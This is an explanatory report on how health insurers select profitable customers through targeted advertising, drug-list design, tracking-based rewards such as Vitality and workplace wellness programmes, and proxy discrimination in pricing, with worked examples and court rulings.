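Aizawa and Kim (2018), in *Advertising and Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*, found that Medicare Advantage insurers advertised more when they could gain more from selection. Brown and colleagues, describing an early version of the research, reported that advertising spending was highest in places where sick and healthy people differed most in cost. Aizawa and Kim also used a statistical model of the market to estimate that advertising was effective in attracting healthy people who had just become eligible for Medicare. Their 2015 working paper reported that insurers targeted both direct mail and mass advertising in this way.

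*Advertising in Health Insurance Markets* compared people on either side of the borders between television markets, who saw different amounts of advertising, and found that it had only a small effect on their choice of insurance. The advertising also seemed to work better in less healthy counties, the opposite of what an insurer seeking healthy customers would want. Insurers may still be aiming their advertising at healthy people without winning many of them.

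The content of an advertisement can also discourage sick people from enrolling, even when the insurer doesn't target who sees it. *The relationship between health plan advertising and market incentives* (Mehrotra, Grier and Dudley, 2006) found that insurers in more competitive markets made more use of advertising aimed at healthier patients. The study analysed 693 print advertisements using ten features that suggested selection, according to a government summary, *Greater competition among health plans is linked to more advertising*. Advertisements with these features became more common between the 1970s and the 1990s.

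KFF's *How Health Insurers and Brokers Are Marketing Medicare* counted nearly 650,000 broadcasts of Medicare television advertisements in nine weeks of late 2022, more than 85% of them for Medicare Advantage plans. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, reports that 26% of broadcasts for these plans showed physically active members, while fewer than 5% showed anyone with an apparent serious health problem or visible disability. Yet 22% of people on Medicare describe their health as fair or poor. These images may be meant to attract healthy people, but advertisers of many other products also prefer to show healthy, active customers.

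### Lookalike audiences, call lists and retention

An insurer can choose its audience more precisely online. To create a lookalike audience, it gives an advertising platform a list of current members. The platform finds those members among its users, then shows the advertisement to other users with similar traits and behaviour.

If the insurer lists all its members, the audience will resemble its ordinary customers, but if it lists only the members on whom it made money, the platform will look for more people like them. The selection would then rest on the platform's behavioural data, and the insurer's own files might contain no purchase or browsing records. None of the economic studies tested whether insurers do this. The NAIC's survey confirmed that some insurers use AI to target online advertising, but it did not establish whether they choose audiences by expected profit.

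In 2025 Blue Shield of California disclosed that a website tracking tool had shared members' data with Google's advertising service between April 2021 and January 2024. It acknowledged that Google might have used the data to target advertisements at those members. Healthcare Dive reported that the breach affected 4.7 million people. Blue Shield said it had installed the tool to improve its services, and the disclosure contains no evidence that the company tried to attract profitable customers.

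Downing reports in *Quantifying Consumer Interest in Medicare Advantage* (2026) that internet searches related to Medicare Advantage have tripled since 2020, while insurers have increased their regional marketing. Online targeting could therefore have more influence, but these trends don't show who sees the advertisements or whether healthier people respond.

Insurers can also use predictions to decide who receives a letter or phone call and which members to keep. Suppose two members are thinking of leaving a plan that receives $10,000 for each. One costs $8,000 and the other $12,000. The insurer has a reason to offer the first member help and a small gift, and to let the second go. Brown and colleagues cite official findings that people who left private plans for traditional Medicare had high costs for their risk scores. Plans may have tried harder to keep profitable members, or sick members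 may have disliked restrictions on which doctors they could see.

An insurer with influence over brokers could also affect who joins its plans without contacting customers itself. About a third of people choosing Medicare coverage seek help, according to Fortune (2025). The US Justice Department alleges that major insurers paid brokerages "hundreds of millions of dollars in kickbacks" to bring customers into their Medicare Advantage plans, which the insurers dispute.

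### Drug lists, hospitals and extra benefits

Insurers can use plan design to separate customers without any data about individuals. People who need a particular drug look for a plan that covers it, so an insurer can avoid these customers by covering the drug badly. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* explains that a service works best for this purpose when people can predict that they will need it and those who use it also tend to use other care. A drug for a chronic illness meets both conditions, while emergency treatment for a broken leg meets neither very well.

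Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, tested whether insurers in the ACA marketplaces designed their drug lists to deter unprofitable customers. They used medical claims to calculate the average cost of people taking each type of drug, then used the official formulas to estimate what an insurer would receive for them. For most types of drug, revenue and cost were close. People taking one type of heart drug cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000. But people taking drugs in a class that includes a treatment for multiple sclerosis cost $61,000 and brought in only $47,000, a loss of $14,000 each.

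The researchers then compared the drug lists of 501 marketplace plans in 2015 with those of about 3,200 self-funded employer plans, which did not have the same reason to avoid these patients. The marketplace plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict the 5% of drug classes whose users they had most reason to avoid. They left the drugs off their lists, required approval before patients could have them, or charged patients much more. Some of these drugs could cost patients over $1,000 a month.

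Insurers also restricted cheap drugs and generics when the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons. This is good evidence of selection, because an insurer that only wanted to save money on drugs would have little reason to restrict cheap ones. Losses may differ now because a temporary programme covered part of the largest claims in 2015, and the government later planned to add prescription data to its risk-adjustment formula. *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees* similarly found that machine learning could detect signals of unprofitability in drug data even after risk adjustment. Neither study used shopping or browsing data.

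An insurer can make similar choices about hospitals. If it leaves out a famous cancer centre, people with cancer have a reason to choose another plan. But the insurer might also leave the centre out because of what the centre charges, and a regulator could not easily tell from the list of hospitals alone which motive mattered more.

Veterans are a recent example of low-cost customers. Many older US veterans can get care from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) as well as Medicare. If a veteran joins a Medicare Advantage plan but uses the VHA, the plan keeps its monthly payment and the VHA pays for the care. This lowers the insurer's expected cost in the profit formula, even if the veteran is quite ill.

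*How Medicare Advantage Plans Market to Veterans* (Hafner, Elkins and colleagues, 2026) identified 51 plans with words such as "patriot" and "valor" in their names. It found 69 marketing items aimed at veterans for 26 of these plans, mostly on insurers' websites and social media. One plan offered unlimited transport to VHA facilities but only 20 one-way trips to other medical facilities. A marketing firm said its campaign for one plan had produced more than 1,000 enrolments in 2025 and over $11 million in revenue, or roughly $11,000 per person.

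Veterans may value these plans, many of which offer dental care or glasses that the Veterans Health Administration does not provide to everyone. But the campaigns show that insurers can attract a profitable group openly, by using flags and a plan's name. Hafner and colleagues reported no use of purchased data.

### Selection in European markets

van Kleef and colleagues compared the rules and incentives in nine health insurance markets, including those of Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Selection through plan design is difficult in Germany, where a fixed package accounts for more than 97% of spending and most contracts with doctors and hospitals are collective. But insurers in all nine markets have substantial freedom to select through other means, such as marketing and customer service.

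An insurer might, for example, answer enquiries from regions with high healthcare costs more slowly, which it could do using only a postal address. Van Kleef and colleagues cite an audit study of German insurers, in which researchers sent similar enquiries from invented applicants and compared the replies.

Dutch insurers can also select customers through supplementary insurance. The law separates it from basic cover, but 99% of people who have it buy both from the same insurer, so an insurer that refuses someone supplementary dental cover may also avoid insuring their basic care. Swiss insurers have considerable freedom in marketing and in designing plans that limit access to specialists, and the Swiss risk-adjustment formula is less detailed than the Dutch one. Behavioural data could be useful to insurers in both countries, but the comparison assessed their opportunities and incentives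 to select customers and did not measure how often they do it.

### A running club for people who buy sports shoes

An insurer could offer free membership of a running club and advertise it only to people who have recently bought sports shoes. Everyone would pay the same premium, and anyone who applied could join. The insurer could reasonably argue that it was advertising to the people most likely to want the benefit. It could also use the same kind of data to tell people who buy blood-sugar test strips about a good diabetes clinic, and few would object.

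An insurer has a financial motive to attract people who buy running shoes only if they cost less than it receives for them. Runners tend to be healthier than other people of the same age, but risk adjustment also reduces what an insurer keeps for people with few illnesses. If a runner costs $1,800 and brings in $1,800 after the risk-adjustment transfer, the advertisement may attract a customer but yields no profit from selection. If the runner brings in $2,400, the insurer gains $600.

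If an insurer advertises a running club only to people who buy running shoes, one way to test its motive is to remove the club from the advertisement. If the insurer still shows the advertisement only to shoe buyers when all it mentions is the premium and the choice of hospitals, their interest in running cannot explain why the insurer chose them. The insurer's records might also show whether it chose them because more of them responded or because they were cheaper to insure.

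Showing the original advertisement to everyone would still cause some selection, since a free running club appeals mainly to people who can run. But a neighbour with severe arthritis would at least learn that the plan existed and might join for its other benefits. Targeting also makes selection harder to detect, because anyone can read a list of benefits, while people who never see an online advertisement have no reason to suspect that an insurer left them out.

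### Whether targeting can help customers

Targeted advertising can benefit people who do not see it if it brings healthy people into the pool. Suppose 100 people with average costs of $6,000 share a community-rated pool, and an advertisement persuades ten uninsured runners who cost $2,000 each to join. The average falls to about $5,640. If the runners were already in the pool with a rival insurer, the average does not change, and the advertiser has spent money only to move them from one company to another.

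Aizawa and Kim estimated that ending advertising in Medicare Advantage would raise premiums by up to 40% for the insurers that advertised, because their members would be sicker on average. They concluded that selection through advertising might leave sick members better off, since healthy members help pay for their care. But if the government overpays for the healthy members, taxpayers also bear part of the cost.

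In a separate study of the ACA marketplaces, Aizawa and Kim found that insurers that spent more on advertising tended to offer plans that served customers better, which supports the argument that advertising can be informative. They also found that insurers advertised too much as they competed for the same customers, while government advertising increased total enrolment without favouring any company.

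Better risk adjustment could remove much of the motive for harmful selection, even without predicting every person's bills. If payments matched the average costs of shoe buyers, for example, an insurer would gain nothing from selecting them, although some would cost much more than others. Geruso and colleagues found that the ACA formulas already came close to matching average costs for most of the patient groups they studied.

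However, insurers can respond to a better formula by looking for its remaining errors, as they appear to have done in Medicare after 2004. Regulators could add more information, such as people's own reports of their health. But van Kleef and colleagues warn that adding diagnoses can encourage insurers to manipulate the records and can weaken their incentive to control costs.

Paying plans more for every member can also weaken the incentive to select, because an insurer that profits from almost anyone has less reason to spend money looking for low-cost customers. By 2007, Medicare was paying private plans at least 13% more than traditional Medicare would have cost, even before any selection. One study that Brown and colleagues cite found less selection in 2007 and 2008 than in the preceding years, but another found almost no change.

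## Premium discounts for customers who agree to be tracked

Insurers can also get behavioural data through consented tracking, in which a customer agrees to share records such as step counts, gym visits or grocery purchases in return for gifts, cash or a lower premium. The customer at least knows about the arrangement, which is often not the case when insurers buy data. For example, Jackson reports in *Rethinking Risk in a Connected World* that one health insurer bought the mailing list of Tennis Monthly magazine because it expected the magazine's readers to make fewer claims.

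Tracking programmes may persuade people to live more healthily, or they may mainly attract people who already do. Two large randomised trials of US workplace programmes found no significant savings in medical costs. In one trial, workers who took part already had much lower medical bills than those who did not.

### How Vitality turns behaviour into rewards

Discovery, a South African financial group that sells insurance and administers medical schemes, runs a programme called Vitality. Generali in Germany and Manulife in Canada offer versions of it. Members can earn small prizes by meeting weekly goals and raise their status in the programme by collecting points over the year.

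The weekly goals start low. According to Discovery's *Vitality Active Rewards updates in 2025*, new members need 25 fitness points in their first week, which they can earn by tracking 2,500 to 4,999 steps, so a single walk can be enough. Members who meet a goal may receive Discovery Miles, which they can spend at partner shops.

The table shows the most points a member can earn in 2026 for four kinds of behaviour or measurement, according to a guide from Discovery Vitality (2025).

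| What Vitality rewards | What it measures | Maximum points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Steps, workouts and gym visits | 25,000 |
| Fitness | How well the heart and lungs supply oxygen during exercise | 10,000 |
| Food purchases | The share of healthy items in a month's shopping | 12,000 per policy |
| Sleep | Its length, regularity and quality | 6,000 per adult |

Members also earn points for health checks and for results in a healthy range. A single member needs 40,000 points for Gold status and 50,000 for Diamond, according to a news report reposted by Magzter. Status determines, among other things, how many free fitness classes a member can book each month.

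Vitality scores groceries with a formula:

Food score = 100 × (healthy items + half the neutral items) ÷ all items

Discovery illustrates the scoring with an invented member called Naledi. In January she buys 20 healthy items, 10 neutral ones and 19 unhealthy ones, so her score is 100 × 25 ÷ 49, or about 51, which earns 100 points. In February she buys only 24 items and earns nothing, because the minimum is 25. In March her score is about 60 and she earns 400 points. A score of 80 or more would earn 1,000 points.

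Naledi is also training for a marathon, and most of her points come from exercise, fitness and a health check. She would earn 48,740 points for the year under the 2025 rules and 54,000 under the 2026 rules. She would move from Gold to Diamond without changing her behaviour, because Discovery raised the points limit for physical activity, added points for sleep and revised the points for food.

The newest addition is sleep, which members can track with a watch, an Oura smart ring or a phone. The phone version uses movement, steps, screen time and screen lighting to estimate when someone is asleep, and asks a few questions each week about how well they slept. Discovery adjusts the resulting score for factors including each member's age, sex, socio-economic circumstances, chronic illnesses and use of healthcare.

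Some rewards become charges if members miss their goals. From October 2025, members with a qualifying Discovery Bank account could get an Oura ring for an activation fee of R999 (rand). They pay nothing more in any month when they meet at least four weekly sleep goals. The monthly charge is up to R417 if they meet none, 75% of that if they meet one or two, and 50% if they meet three. The arrangement lasts 24 months, though Discovery waived the charges until April 2026.

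### Where tracking changes the premium

Discovery's 2026 guide lists "premium paybacks" for life insurance but no discount on medical scheme contributions. An undated Discovery Vitality brochure advertised a refund of up to 50% of life insurance premiums every five years. In South Africa, Vitality's clearest effect on premiums is therefore in life insurance rather than health insurance.

Generali used Vitality status to adjust the price of disability insurance, which pays people who can no longer do their job. According to OLG München's *Unwirksamkeit von Überschuss- und Übermittlungsklausel in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2022), a ruling by Munich's appeal court, from the third year of the policy bronze status could raise the net premium by 2.00% from the previous year, and silver by 0.75%. Gold could lower it by 0.50% and platinum by 1.25%. These figures assumed that Generali did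 not change how it shared out its surplus, the money left over when claims cost less than expected.

Such small changes add up over time. Suppose two customers each pay €100 a month and then spend five years at opposite ends of the scale:

Bronze: €100 × 1.02⁵ = €110.41

Platinum: €100 × 0.9875⁵ = €93.90

The bronze customer ends up paying about 18% more, unless the insurer's limits on premium changes narrow the gap.

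Swiss insurers may not offer such discounts on basic health cover. According to an answer to a parliamentary question, printed in rosenfluh.ch's *Xundheit in Baern*, bonus programmes may not reduce basic premiums in return for particular behaviour or disadvantage groups at higher risk.

### Wellness rewards in the United States

US employers can tie much larger sums to health cover through wellness programmes, which encourage healthy habits or health checks. More than four in five large firms offered such a programme in 2018, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*.

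The ACA raised the limit on rewards that depend on a worker's health or habits from 20% to 30% of the cost of coverage, and to 50% for programmes to reduce tobacco use (Jones, Molitor and Reif, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*). The average family premium in 2017 was $18,764, so the 30% limit would have allowed a reward of about $5,600. KFF estimated that year that only 13% of large firms offered incentives above $500 a year, and only 4% more than $1,000.

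The ACA also requires employers to offer workers a reasonable alternative if a medical condition makes the usual standard unreasonably difficult or unsafe for them. Someone with heart disease who cannot join a running programme might earn the same reward by attending a class.

An employer can describe the same difference in price as a discount or a penalty. Suppose 100 workers each contribute $2,000 a year towards their health plan, and the employer offers $500 off to the 60 who join a wellness programme. If medical costs stay the same and the employer still wants to collect $200,000, it has to raise the standard contribution to $2,300:

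60 × $1,800 + 40 × $2,300 = $200,000

If 60 of an employer's 100 workers agree to be tracked for a $500 premium discount, and the employer funds it by raising everyone's contribution by $300, those who join save $200 and the other 40 pay $300 more. The employer could avoid the increase if the programme cut its medical costs by at least $30,000. Otherwise, when the 40 are sicker or poorer than their colleagues, the discount moves costs onto them, even though nobody has set their premiums according to their health.

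### Changing habits or sorting people

Jones and colleagues tested both possibilities in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study. In July 2016 they invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois to take part, and 4,834 completed the first survey. They randomly assigned 3,300 of them to be offered a wellness programme and the other 1,534 to a control group. The programme provided health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and activities such as tai chi and weight-management classes. Employees offered the programme could attend during paid working time and earn between $50 and $350 in the first year, depending on their randomly assigned payment group.

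Before the programme began, participants had spent $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who declined the offer. They were also more likely to have used the campus gym or entered a local running event, and less likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter of employees.

The Illinois workplace wellness programme had no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes that researchers measured in the first year, including medical spending, exercise, sick leave and self-reported health. More people reported having had a health screening, and more believed that managers cared about their health, though the second effect disappeared after the first year. NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program* (2018) reported average medical spending of $566 a month among people offered the programme and $562 in the control group. The researchers still found no savings after 30 months.

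The researchers also analysed the same programme using the method of many earlier studies, which was to compare participants with non-participants. This method suggested large savings, in line with the earlier results, but the apparent savings came from existing differences between the two groups, not from the programme. Public agencies and research foundations paid for the study, and an outside researcher replicated the analysis.

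An employer could profit from this sorting even if the programme improved nobody's health. Jones and colleagues calculated that the programme would pay for itself if it raised the share of low-spending participants in the workforce by 4.3 percentage points. But the programme had no detectable effect on which employees stayed, so the university did not gain in this way during the study.

A second trial took place at BJ's Wholesale Club, a US retail chain with nearly 33,000 workers at 160 sites. Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker randomly chose 20 sites to offer a wellness programme and compared them with the other 140, according to WJCT's *How Well Do Workplace Wellness Programs Work?* Workers completed a health questionnaire, had their blood pressure and blood sugar tested, and could take up to eight classes. Randomising whole sites let the trial also capture how colleagues influenced one another.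 Song and Baicker published the first results in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019).

After 18 months, workers at sites with the programme reported exercising more and managing their weight better, but their blood pressure, blood sugar and body mass index had not improved, MinnPost reported. Absenteeism had not fallen either. Workers may have changed their habits too little to affect the tests, or may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A three-year follow-up, which compared 25 sites that had the programme with 135 that did not, again found no significant difference in health, medical spending or staff retention, according to MedCity News (2021). These results contrast with a widely cited 2010 review, co-written by Song and Baicker themselves, that found large savings from wellness programmes.

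Neither trial tested Vitality directly. Both programmes relied on screening and classes rather than daily tracking, and the Illinois rewards were far below the legal limit. A programme that checks someone's steps every week and charges for missed goals might change behaviour more.

Two of Discovery's own figures could reflect sorting. The company reports that members who fall asleep within an hour of their usual time have hospital costs 9% lower than those who do not, but pain, a new baby or shift work can disturb someone's sleep. Discovery calls its sleep score a measure of sleep's "causal impact" on health, though the guide does not report a randomised test. The company also says that over 295,000 members have received points for their fitness level and that more than 60% of them had good fitness or better. Unfit people, however, have less reason to have their fitness measured.

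### Knowing what the insurer collects

Consent is a stronger defence of tracking when customers know what they are sharing and how it will affect them, can refuse without losing much, and can control the behaviour the insurer measures. Courts in Switzerland and Germany have found problems with how insurers met the first condition.

Helsana, a Swiss health insurer, ran an app called Helsana+ through its supplementary insurance company. Customers collected points, for example by sharing exercise data from Apple Health or Google Fit, and exchanged them for cash, goods or vouchers. According to Helsana, more than 90,000 people took part. People who had only basic insurance with the group could also join. When they signed up, the app asked them to let the supplementary company obtain their data from the group's basic insurers.

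The Swiss data protection commissioner objected and took Helsana to court in 2018. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court found that this consent did not meet the requirements of data protection law (*Press release regarding judgment A-3548/2018*, 2019) and banned the company from using data it had acquired this way. The commissioner then told Helsana that participants must be able to see clearly which uses of their data they are agreeing to (EDÖB, 2019).

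The commissioner also lost on the cash payments to people who had only basic insurance, which looked like a way to avoid the ban on discounts. The court held that even if they were, they would not breach data protection law, because the relevant insurance rules are not meant to protect customers' privacy. It left open whether the payments were a hidden premium cut. Helsana nevertheless told the public that the court had found its approach compatible with the Health Insurance Act, although the court had expressly declined to decide that question.

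In Germany, a consumer association challenged the terms of Generali's disability policy. Under the contract, healthy behaviour could change a customer's premium, but the terms did not explain by how much. The Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) ruled that customers must be able to judge, when they sign, whether the tracked policy is worth choosing over an ordinary one. The judges added that the contract did not make clear that a customer with the best possible status would get no discount in a year without a surplus, or that the size of anyone's discount could depend on how healthily other customers behaved.

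Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the challenge on 12 June 2024. It ruled two clauses void because they were unclear and unfair, according to *Streit um Fitness-Tarif*. The Forschungsstelle für Versicherungswesen's *Telematiktarife in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2024) notes that the court did not ban tracked policies as such. Generali said its Vitality programme was unaffected, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Jogging enthusiasts may now enjoy decreased fees thanks to a ruling*.

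### Refusing without a penalty

Under the second void clause, Generali would treat customers who left Vitality or objected to sharing their status as if they had not behaved healthily. A customer who still ran every morning but no longer wanted to report it could therefore pay the same as one who never exercised.

The Munich judges objected mainly because the wording also covered lapses that were not the customer's fault, such as a gym or the insurer failing to pass on a record. They did not rule that an insurer must treat customers who refuse to share data the same as those who agree. A clearer clause that penalised only customers who chose to stop sharing might therefore survive.

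A customer's freedom to refuse also depends on how much the discount is worth to them. Someone who turns down half-price cinema tickets loses much less than someone who turns down a large premium discount. Suppose an employer offers the full 30% reward on family cover, about $5,600 at 2017 prices. For a worker earning $200,000 a year, this is less than 3% of pay, and refusing is mostly a matter of preference. For a colleague earning $35,000, it is 16% of pay and may determine whether the family has insurance at all. The lower-paid worker has little real choice, even though both would give the same consent.

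### Controlling the behaviour

A programme that counts only steps offers nothing to a wheelchair user, however active they are. Manulife's *Rewards and benefits* describes a partial remedy in Canada, where members can earn 10 points either by walking 5,000 steps or by exercising for 15 minutes at 60% of their maximum heart rate. A wheelchair user could use the second option if the tracker measures their heart rate accurately. Jackson cites a 2022 review suggesting that wearables may measure heart rate less reliably on darker skin. A wheelchair user with dark skin might therefore have both fewer ways to earn points and a less accurate device for recording them.

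The Swiss member of parliament Birrer-Heimo (2018) made this objection more broadly, arguing in *Entsolidarisierung in der Grundversicherung verhindern* that Helsana+ discriminated against people who were sick, disabled, elderly, unathletic or uncomfortable with technology. Alternatives such as Manulife's can help some of these people but cannot make exercise equally easy for everyone.

In Jackson's article, Dorothy Andrews, a data scientist at the NAIC, says that driving late at night may indicate risk to a car insurer, but that someone on a night shift may have no choice. The same reasoning applies to Vitality's sleep score, which rewards people for falling asleep within a recommended window.

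Suppose a nurse with an Oura ring works nights for two weeks out of every four and misses the sleep goal both weeks. If the nurse meets the other two goals, the charge for the month is still 75% of R417, or about R313. Vitality sets each member a personal weekly goal, which could make this less likely if the goal adapts to the nurse's shifts. But the 500 monthly points towards status require an average score of at least 75, whatever hours the member works. The score may correctly show that shift work is bad for the nurse's health, but the employer can change the rota more easily than the nurse can.

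### How refusal can become a signal of bad risk

Even when sharing data is voluntary, enough people may share it to make refusing expensive. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose an insurer is allowed to base premiums on health, and five customers expect medical bills of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Before anyone shares data, the insurer charges each customer the average, $6,000.

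If the insurer offers to charge people what their data predicts, the first two customers have an obvious reason to accept. The other three then cost an average of $8,000, so the insurer raises their price. Now the $6,000 customer gains by sharing too, which raises the average for the last two to $9,000. The $8,000 customer then shares for the same reason, and the one who remains pays $10,000. Sharing was voluntary, but the insurer has still worked out that person's cost from their refusal to share.

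The process can stop early if people dislike being tracked. Suppose each customer would give up $1,500 to keep their data private. The first three would still share, because each saves at least $2,000. The $8,000 customer would refuse, because sharing would save them only $1,000. That leaves two people in the untracked group at $9,000 each, so the $8,000 customer pays $1,000 more than their expected cost to keep their data private. If a customer who expects bills of only $2,000 valued privacy enough to refuse too, the insurer would overcharge that person by far more.

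Unravelling is slower in real programmes than in this example, because trackers predict costs imperfectly and many customers do not know how they compare with others. Generali's largest annual reduction was 1.25%, which might not persuade someone who values their privacy. The Illinois results still suggest that refusal is some indication of higher costs, since the workers who declined to take part had higher medical bills.

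Community rating bars an insurer from offering the healthiest customers a lower premium, but it does not necessarily prevent payments outside the premium. If an insurer gives $300 in cash to customers who share proof of regular exercise, those customers effectively pay $300 less than everyone else, even though the official premium is the same for all.

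## Discrimination through proxies and the other harms

A purchase, an address, an unpaid bill or a refusal to be tracked can reveal something about a person's health. When a law forbids insurers from pricing on a trait such as race, disability or genetic risk, these records may let them do so anyway, sometimes unknowingly. Researchers have worked out how this happens and have found signs of it in car insurance data. The best-documented bias in healthcare involved an algorithm that chose patients for extra help, not one that set premiums.

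### What counts as discrimination

Insurers discriminate in the everyday sense whenever they charge two people different prices. For most kinds of insurance other than health, US state laws forbid only "unfair discrimination". Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain that under these laws an insurer can generally use a trait if and only if it predicts risk. Charging left-handed people more without evidence that they cost more to insure would be actuarially unfair and so break this rule.

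Legislators sometimes forbid insurers to use accurate predictions too. Insurers used to charge victims of domestic violence more, or refuse to cover them, because they faced a greater risk of death, injury and property damage. Many states banned this practice.

Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. In the mid-twentieth century, after laws barred banks and insurers from considering race, many of them instead refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. This was still intentional discrimination, even though an address looks neutral, because the firms used it as a proxy for race.

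Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the reason. Proxy discrimination is the narrower case in which the neutral variable is also useful to the insurer at least partly because it stands in for the protected trait. The insurer need not intend this or even be aware of it.

Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose algorithm raises the price for members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for Black Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Many members probably have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to its model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims about as well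 as before, so the higher price is not proxy discrimination by race, although it has a disparate impact on Black customers.

### Clothing, vitamins, bills and postcodes

The same check gives different results for different records. Prenatal vitamins are the clearest proxy. People who buy them tend to have higher medical costs because many are pregnant, so the purchase should add very little to a model's cost prediction once the model includes pregnancy. Prince has argued that US privacy laws leave a vast amount of reproductive data unprotected, which makes discrimination by proxy "essentially inevitable", according to Skadden Fellowships' *Anya Prince Reports on Pregnancy Discrimination and the Rise of AI* (2024). That argument was about employers, but a purchase record can also reveal a pregnancy to an insurer.

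Whether plus-size clothing purchases are a proxy for a forbidden trait depends on the market. Buyers in Milliman's data tended to be less healthy, so the purchases are a proxy for health. An ACA insurer may not price on health, either directly or through a proxy. A stop-loss insurer may price an employer's coverage on its workers' health, so health is not a forbidden trait in that market. The purchases could still be a proxy for disability if disability explains part of their link to cost.

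Missed bills are harder to classify. A person may pay late because illness has cut their income, because they have always been poor, or because they are careless about deadlines and perhaps about taking their medicine. Late payment is a proxy for illness only in the first case. Prince and Schwarcz describe a similar problem in car and home insurance, where insurers use credit information to predict claims. Minority customers almost certainly pay more as a result. But Prince and Schwarcz say much of the evidence suggests that credit information predicts claims because it measures how careful people are, in which case it is not a proxy for race or income.

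A postcode can indicate what local hospitals charge, how polluted the air is or who lives in the area. The ACA lets premiums vary between areas that each state defines, and Prince and Schwarcz accept location as a factor because it predicts costs for reasons unrelated to an individual's health. An insurer free to draw its own boundaries could charge different premiums in a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly white one whose residents use the same hospitals, and hospital prices could not explain the difference.

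### Why deleting a trait does not remove it

Even if an insurer deletes race and disability from its records to avoid discrimination, a model trained on the remaining data will still use anything that correlates with high costs. If people with a disability have higher costs and also tend to buy certain products, the model will predict higher costs for people who buy those products. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this proxy discrimination is inevitable when a forbidden trait predicts costs in a way that no permitted data captures more directly.

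Their clearest example is Huntington's disease. People with a particular genetic change are almost certain to develop it, and no other fact about them predicts it as well. A program without access to genetic test results could instead use family history, or visits to the website of a Huntington's support group. If the insurer removed those, the program could use television viewing, spending or location. Each substitute is less accurate than a test, but a program with thousands of variables can combine many of them.

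Collecting more data sometimes solves the problem of proxy discrimination. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that uses purchases at a men's clothing shop as a proxy for gender. Gender predicts claims mainly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men, so an insurer that can measure sudden braking has less need to infer gender from purchases. But no such substitute exists when the trait itself causes the cost, as with the Huntington's gene, and more data only makes the people who carry it easier to identify.

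### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in two groups. People in group A cost $4,000 a year on average, people in group B cost $8,000, and the law forbids pricing by group. Half of the customers buy a certain brand of tea. The tea has no effect on health, but 80% of buyers belong to group B, compared with 20% of non-buyers.

The insurer deletes the group from its records and predicts costs from tea purchases alone:

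Price for buyers = 0.8 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $7,200

Price for non-buyers = 0.2 × $8,000 + 0.8 × $4,000 = $4,800

Tea drinkers pay $2,400 more even though drinking tea is harmless. Those in group A pay $3,200 more than their expected cost, because the insurer in effect treats them as members of group B.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, offer a remedy in two steps. The insurer first estimates costs with the group included. The model then learns that the tea makes no difference, since people in A cost $4,000 and people in B cost $8,000 whether they drink it or not. Next, the insurer averages the two estimates over a fixed mix of groups, which is the same for every customer:

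Price = (cost if in A × fixed share of A) + (cost if in B × fixed share of B)

With a half-and-half mix of the two groups' costs, everyone pays $6,000. The blind model used each customer's purchases to estimate the chance that they belonged to each group, then weighted the two costs by that estimate. The fixed mix uses the same weights for every customer, so the price doesn't depend on that estimate.

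The remedy preserves any effect the behaviour itself has on costs. If the tea added $500 to each drinker's costs in both groups, the blind model would charge drinkers $7,700 and everyone else $4,800. Under the remedy, the prices would be $6,500 and $6,000, a difference of exactly $500.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which most smokers are women and women make more claims than men. An insurer that ignored gender would expect 0.229 claims a year from each smoker. The method gives 0.200, because part of the apparent effect of smoking came from most smokers being women. If most smokers were men, ignoring gender would hide some of smoking's effect on claims, and the method would raise the price for smokers. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that the economists Pope and Sydnor described essentially the same procedure in 2011.

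Evidence from real customers comes from car insurance. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports that the same researchers studied a portfolio of motor policies and found that standard pricing models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on the price. The finding does not cover the premiums these drivers actually paid.

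### Objections to the averaging method

Removing a group's influence is difficult in practice because the insurer must first know who belongs to the group. Many insurers know their customers' sex, but few know their religion or sexual orientation. Customers may find questions about these traits intrusive and answer untruthfully. Prince and Schwarcz add that an insurer might be tempted to use a forbidden trait after discovering how strongly it predicts costs, and that a law requiring the calculation could face a constitutional challenge. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses part of the data problem by considering insurers that have only privacy-protected versions of the sensitive data.

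The method can also leave an insurer short of money. In the smoking example, the adjusted prices cover 110.77 claims, but customers made 112. The insurer can close the gap by calculating prices as if 48.3% of customers were women, instead of the true share of 44.8%. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the true share the most natural choice but says others may be justified. Two insurers could therefore both follow the method and charge the same person different prices.

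Some critics want a fair price to produce equal results for each group, which this method does not promise. When the tea costs $500 in its own right, members of group B still pay $6,400 on average and members of group A pay $6,100, because more people in B drink it. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a case in which the protected trait gave no extra information about claims once the insurer knew the permitted facts. Few people would call an accurate price discriminatory in that case, but it still failed three common tests of group fairness:

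- The range of prices should be the same in every group.
- Among people with the same actual claims, prices should not depend on the group.
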